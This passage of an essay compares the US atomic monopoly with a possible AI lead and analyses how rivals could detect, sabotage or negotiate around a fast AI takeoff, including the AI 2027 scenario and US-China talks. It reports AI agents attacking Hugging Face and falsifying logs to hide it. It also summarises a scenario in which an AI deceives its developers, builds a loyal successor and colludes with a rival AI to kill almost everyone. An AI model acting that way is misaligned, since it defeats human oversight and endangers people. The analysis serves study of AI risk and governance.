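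The committee nevertheless favoured using atomic weapons early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. It thought the bomb would help the Allies win with fewer casualties, provided other forces followed up the attack. This would have been a large advantage in a long war, but well short of Bostrom's standard of world domination.

Assuming that every bomb would arrive was optimistic. A later study of OFFTACKLE, a plan to drop 220 bombs on 104 cities, estimated that in one scenario 153 would reach the right areas. At the same rate, about 100 of TROJAN's bombs would reach its 70 cities.

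### How the Soviet Union caught up

Even before it had a bomb, the Soviet Union could respond to an atomic attack by overrunning much of Western Europe with its army. It also had excellent spies, who collected what one Soviet source put at 10,000 typed pages, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). In 1943 they reported that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, supplied a very detailed account of the bomb used on Nagasaki.

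By the usual estimate, espionage saved the Soviet bomb program one to two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that figure in 1950, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov later agreed that it saved "maybe one or two years at most", as quoted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). He pointed out that Soviet workers still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium and explosives themselves. Without the spies, the first Soviet test might have come in August 1950, when the United States would have had roughly 320 bombs, or in August 1951, when it would have had roughly 500. Espionage may therefore have deprived the United States of the strongest years of its monopoly.

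Stolen information did not always help the Soviet Union. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. The main design was unworkable, but Soviet scientists kept trying to make it work until 1954.

Soviet leaders knew about the American project, but they felt no urgency even on the eve of the first American test, according to a summary of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme and told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, that he could have anything he asked for, according to The New York Review of Books. The Soviet Union therefore took four years from full commitment to a test, compared with about three for the United States.

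The United States had tried to slow its rivals by buying up uranium, and by the end of the war it and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. Kurchatov said that uranium captured in Germany let him build his first plutonium reactor about a year sooner. Ord thinks the attempt could not have worked for long, because low-grade ore is too common.

### Why the United States did not strike

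At first, the United States proposed to give up its monopoly. Its Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under the control of an international body. Supporters of international control wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear technology without losing its benefits (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

Some officers preferred to attack before the Soviet Union could. In a classified memorandum in 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated preventive war with atomic weapons. A few months earlier, a board evaluating atomic tests at Bikini had recommended that the United States prepare to strike first if an enemy seemed about to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider the recommendation, marked the relevant paragraphs for him, and called it a political decision.

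The best-known public proposals for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff dismissed him from his post.

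Truman thought preventive war was foolish. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. Gentile adds that the advocates had no clear answer to what would justify an attack. Hostile speeches hardly seemed enough, and it was unclear whether possessing a bomb would be. An attack would also have violated a widespread belief that America should never strike first.

A threat might have required fewer bombs than a war, especially since the Soviet Union did not know the size of the American stockpile. Hardly any Americans knew it either. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained in 1949 that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. During the Berlin blockade, Truman sent B-29s to Britain, apparently as a warning, although the planes could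 not carry atomic bombs. The warning may have helped discourage Soviet attacks on the airlift, but the blockade continued for another ten months.

American leaders also thought they had more time. Experts had expected a Soviet bomb no earlier than 1952, and probably later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. Holloway writes that the United States knew very little about Soviet progress and had only just built a system that could detect a test. Without that system, the end of the monopoly might have remained secret.

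### Too short, unused, or too early

One explanation, from a commenter on the LessWrong post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, is that four years was too short to produce a decisive advantage, though ten might have been enough. The stockpile and war plans support this view, at least for the years before 1949.

In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, JoshuaFox suggests that the United States could have used its first few bombs on Soviet cities and kept making more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another commenter similarly thinks the United States probably could have stopped the Soviet Union from getting the bomb but chose not to. The discussion also cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could retaliate.

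Lumifer replies that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities might have prompted it to invade the rest of Europe. Destroying only the Soviet bomb programme would have been a more modest aim, but American planners knew too little about the programme to be confident of finding every important site. The United States did choose not to attack, but there is no good evidence that an attack would have given it control of the Soviet Union.

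The advantage may instead have been greatest after the monopoly ended. The American lead in the second series grew from 234 bombs at the end of 1949 to 1,316 at the end of 1953, and the new bombs were more powerful. The United States also began to spend far more on its forces. Truman decided to triple the defence budget after the Korean War began in June 1950, according to *America's Cold Warrior*.

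A larger lead in bombs did not necessarily make the United States more able to win a war. Time's *Background For War* (1950) recalled the magazine's 1945 argument that 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000. By that reasoning, the Soviet Union needed only enough bombs to destroy America's industrial centres, however many more the United States had. Time reported that most military men expected the Soviet Union to have a couple of hundred soon. It actually had about five at the end of 1950 and did not reach 200 until 1955.

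The United States was therefore probably in a stronger position to attack in the early 1950s than at any time during its monopoly. But by then Soviet bombs could threaten its allies in Europe, and American leaders still did not want a preventive war. More bombs in 1947 would have made domination more feasible, but the political objections would have remained.

### Leads in other strategic technologies

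Four years was a long lead by the standards of the Cold War. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares six technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important. His lags, which he calls very approximate, are these:

| Technology | Leader | Lag of the other superpower, months |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
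| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

The Soviet lag on the hydrogen bomb shrinks from 36 months to nine if a test in August 1953 counts as catching up. As Ord notes, that test used fusion but got most of its power from fission.

Half of these leads were shorter than China's current six-month lag in AI, and none gave the leader a decisive advantage. But six examples are few, and a satellite or a human in orbit could hardly have won a war. Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison with AI because they need no new factories. One example is public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. British government cryptographers knew its main ideas in the early 1970s, and academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978.

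### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The monopoly shows that a lead in invention is not necessarily a lead in power, and that a leader can badly misjudge how long its lead will last. Ord infers that important AI ideas would leak within about two months to two years, even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. He admits that Soviet intelligence had unusual advantages, including many communist sympathisers in the West. The attempt to corner the uranium supply resembles the export controls on AI chips, but advanced chips are much harder to replace than high-grade ore.

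The most important difference is that AI can help to build better AI, while the 50 bombs the United States owned in 1948 could not help it to design the next one. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, in which AI needs nine months to become the main source of its own improvement and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI became the main source of its own improvement.

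AI might also shorten conversion by designing factories and planning production, but the Manhattan Project suggests a limit. About 60 per cent of its budget went on enriching uranium, and building the plant accounted for 89 per cent of the cost of the main enrichment method. Better designers might have made that plant cheaper, but the United States would still have had to build it.

In another respect, the United States had an easier task in 1945 than it would have now, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons. To turn an AI lead over China into a decisive advantage, the United States would have to overcome China's nuclear deterrent.

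## Whether a rival can respond in time

China can deny the United States a decisive advantage without matching American AI, but it has to notice the danger, decide what to do, and act before the advantage is in place. Most of its possible responses use spies, missiles, minerals and diplomats that it already has, so a six-month lag in AI slows them very little.

### Noticing

Some parts of AI development are hard to hide. Satellite images can show a large data centre under construction long before it is used to train a model, and Katzke and Futerman list energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity as other clues. A rival can learn more by testing a model, but only after the developer releases it. Espionage could reveal the rest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough for a spy to monitor projects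 at most AI companies.

A software intelligence explosion would give fewer outward signs, because buildings and electricity use might not change at all. Outsiders may therefore be slow to notice one. Even with inside access, METR reported the speed-up at Anthropic about 13 months after it began. A Chinese analyst relying on published documents would have learned of it a year late.

Developers can also be slow to notice what their own systems are doing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

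### Deciding

Governments can decide within days when the threat is plain. American analysts identified Soviet missiles in Cuba on 15 October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade a week later, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October. But they can also deliberate for too long. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

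An AI project looks more like the Chinese programme than the missiles in Cuba, because the danger lies in what it may lead to. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. But a striking demonstration can change minds quickly. The article also reports that Mythos Preview alarmed both governments, and that they were discussing an emergency channel within about a month of its release.

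### Acting

The times in this table are rough judgements based on past cases, not measurements.

| Response | Time to take effect | Does the follower need advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency investment | months to pool existing chips, 1 to 3 years to build data centres, longer for chip factories | no, though it would help |
| Stealing the leader's model | weeks to years, depending on access | no, but it needs chips to run the model |
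| Cyber sabotage | months or years to prepare, hours to carry out | probably, once AI runs the defences |
| Missile strikes on data centres | days to weeks | no |
| Trade or mineral embargo | days to announce, months to hurt | no |
| Nuclear threat | days to weeks | no |
| Preventive war | months | no |
| Negotiated halt | about a year for a simple pledge, several years for a treaty with inspections | no |

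Investment is the safest response but one of the slowest. A country that began building data centres when it noticed a software intelligence explosion would probably finish after the explosion was over. Theft can be much faster if spies are already in place.

China could also cut off supplies. It restricted exports of rare earths in April 2025, and by May a shortage had stopped a Ford factory in Chicago for a week. It has suspended a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. An embargo would put pressure on the American government, but it would not switch off chips that were already installed. A blockade or invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would stop new supplies but not research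 on existing chips.

A rival can make nuclear threats quickly, and they work without advanced AI as long as enough of its nuclear forces could survive an attack. But a threat to start a nuclear war over a training run is hard to believe until the rival's own survival is visibly at stake.

If a takeoff lasts a few months, most of the responses quick enough to interrupt it are dangerous. A slower takeoff would leave time to invest and negotiate.

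### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of a response could deter a country from seeking AI dominance. They expect major powers to sabotage any rival's attempt before it succeeded, because it would endanger them whether the rival controlled its AI or lost control of it. Since each power knows this, none would dare to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

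They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil its training runs, for example by tampering with data or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack its data centres or power plants.
4. Missiles destroy these sites.
5. The attacker threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think the leader could not protect itself in time. Putting a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else the leader valued.

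If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a lead of months would almost never become decisive. But their theory faces several difficulties. The first is that a state can't deter a project it doesn't know about, and a software intelligence explosion could advance a long way within a few months. They reply that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, and suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. Nobody has built such a system that both sides trust.

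It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tolerate everyday AI services and attack only "destabilizing" projects, such as fully autonomous AI research, but AI takes over research gradually. Even with inside access, METR could only estimate that the speed-up at Anthropic was between 1.3 and 3 times. If the trigger were a doubling of speed, two honest inspectors could disagree about whether Anthropic had reached it.

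Sabotage also works less well if the leader has many data centres. If the earlier estimates of America's advantage in computing power are right, an attacker would have to destroy between 60 and 94 per cent of American capacity to bring it down to China's level. Forethought's formula implies that destroying half of a project's chips would slow its software progress by only about a third. The project could also keep spare copies of its weights elsewhere. An attacker could concentrate on the leading laboratory, but the others would carry on. Frontier training still needs very large sites, which helps the attacker, but Katzke and Futerman accept that control would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many smaller ones.

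Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the problem of escalation. Better monitoring, aided by AI, might make frontier projects very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, leaving only missile attacks, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to prepare more cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, publish the steps of the escalation ladder so that nobody mistakes one for another, and build data centres far from cities. These measures would reduce the deaths from an attack, but a missile strike on American soil would still risk nuclear war.

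Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the AI powers' situation, but the evidence for this is thin. OpenAI has publicly announced that it plans to automate AI research, and no government is known to have tried to stop it by sabotage. Covert attacks could have gone unnoticed, since training runs often go wrong, but a target that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary failure isn't deterred. The theory is more convincing as a prediction of what governments might do once they were badly frightened, though by then they might have only weeks to prepare.

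### Why belief in a decisive lead is dangerous

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that if China's government does understand this, it must see an American project as a threat to its survival and has a reason to attack before the project is finished. China might choose a limited attack with cyber weapons or conventional missiles, hoping that the United States would not risk nuclear war in return. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind in such a race regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

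American secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If China can steal the research, it keeps up and the lead disappears. If it can't, it has a stronger reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

- China hasn't realised what superintelligence could do, in which case the main reason for racing disappears too;
- the United States hides its progress, which they think unlikely at the scale required;
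- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race itself.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. If he is right, a six-month lead could be safer than the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants, because a longer lead might persuade China that it could no longer win by competing.

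The argument doesn't show that China would attack. An attack brings an immediate risk of retaliation, while the harm it would prevent is uncertain and in the future. The United States faced a similar choice over the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s and the Chinese one in the 1960s, and did not attack either time. The first condition is also weaker than it looks, because China might pursue advanced AI for commercial reasons without expecting a decisive advantage, and the United States could still want to stay ahead.

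Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would be better off holding back, provided each trusts the other to do the same. In their numerical example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The numbers are only illustrative, but this low threshold is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections that are far from perfect could still be useful.

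### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a loss of control would have to look before two rival states chose to pause. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on building superintelligence.

In their model, each state either races or pauses. Racing raises its chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a loss of control is worth −C to both states. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, where W is the *winner's advantage*. If W is 0, the loser does as well as the winner, perhaps because the benefits spread. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. W depends partly on how quickly winning brings a military advantage, so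 it is higher if a short lead is enough to gain one.

A state pauses in response to a rival's pause if

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^−B) / 0.15 − 1,

where P is its chance of winning when both make the same choice and B is the boost from racing. It pauses even while its rival races if

C ≥ 0.85W(1 − P)(e^B − 1) / 0.15 − 1.

The next table applies these formulas to two evenly matched states, with B at 1.5, the value behind the paper's main example.

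| Winner's advantage W | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 0.3 | always | C above 2.0 |
| 0 | always | always |

When the winner takes everything, both states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, which is the situation Katzke and Futerman describe, either a joint pause or a joint race can last, depending on what each state expects of the other. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

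A long lead may make the leader more careful and the follower more reckless. If the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning when both race or both pause, it always pauses, because it will probably win anyway. But with W at 1, the follower keeps racing unless C is above 3.9.

If the model is right, claims about decisive leads can make a pause harder to reach, because they raise W. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think an AI that could defeat a great power would also be far more dangerous to lose control of, so C rises with W. Either could be right, depending on whether leaders' estimate of W or of C rises faster.

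Roussel and colleagues leave out most of what makes response time important. The states in their model choose once, can't see or sabotage each other's projects, and stop when one of them builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes. These show growing public concern, but not that either government would put C above 1.6.

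### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month a race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent's models are about six months behind, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. China responds by merging its AI companies' research and building a huge, heavily guarded data centre beside a nuclear power station.

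In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on the Chinese company DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. Both countries move forces towards Taiwan. The theft brings DeepCent much closer to OpenBrain, but it still has far fewer chips.

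AI then takes over the research at OpenBrain. American officials worry that a six-month lead could leave the country that is behind defenceless against cyberattacks, and they draw up plans to strike Chinese data centres if necessary. By the autumn, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and DeepCent is two months behind. At that speed, the gap equals more than eight years of ordinary progress.

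In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest AI is working against them, and in October the finding leaks to the public. A small committee of company executives and government officials must then decide whether to stop using the AI, knowing that a pause could cost them the lead. The scenario has two endings:

- **Race.** The committee carries on. The AI builds a successor loyal to itself, and the American and Chinese AIs later agree on a sham peace treaty that serves their own goals. In 2030 the AI they have jointly created kills almost everyone.
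- **Slowdown.** The committee stops, confirms that the AI was deceiving them, and rebuilds it in a form that people can monitor. The government gives OpenBrain the chips of other American companies to keep it ahead. In 2028 China's AI secretly betrays its own government in a deal with the American one. The United States comes out on top, with great power in the hands of the committee.

Neither country wins by disarming the other in a surprise attack, and the outcome depends more on the speed of the takeoff than on China's lag alone. Because AI goes from matching the best programmers to far surpassing people in less than a year, China has no time to build more chip factories, and a two-month lead looks too valuable to give up. In a five-year takeoff, the committee could pause for two months and lose little.

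AI 2027 also assumes that China's defences defeat sabotage and that neither government carries out its plans for strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues would expect attacks to continue until one worked. How the scenario ends depends mainly on whether people pause in time to fix an AI that has turned against them. If OpenBrain's AI had been loyal from the start, the committee would probably have won by racing, without the pause. The scenario is presented as one plausible future, and it shows how these assumptions fit together but not that they are true.

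### Contact between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed on very little that would slow AI development. Their presidents first discussed a channel for AI emergencies in California in November 2023. A year later, in Peru, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. President Trump's administration did not at first continue the talks.

At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would count or what each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας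 για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had been established. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether they had held a formal session by late November.

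Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when they would apply. Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this promise.

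A channel between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. But China would not learn through the channel that an American laboratory had quietly automated its research, because that isn't an accident. Only inspections or spying would reveal it, and neither government has announced any inspections.

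The United States and China have kept competing over chips during their talks. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
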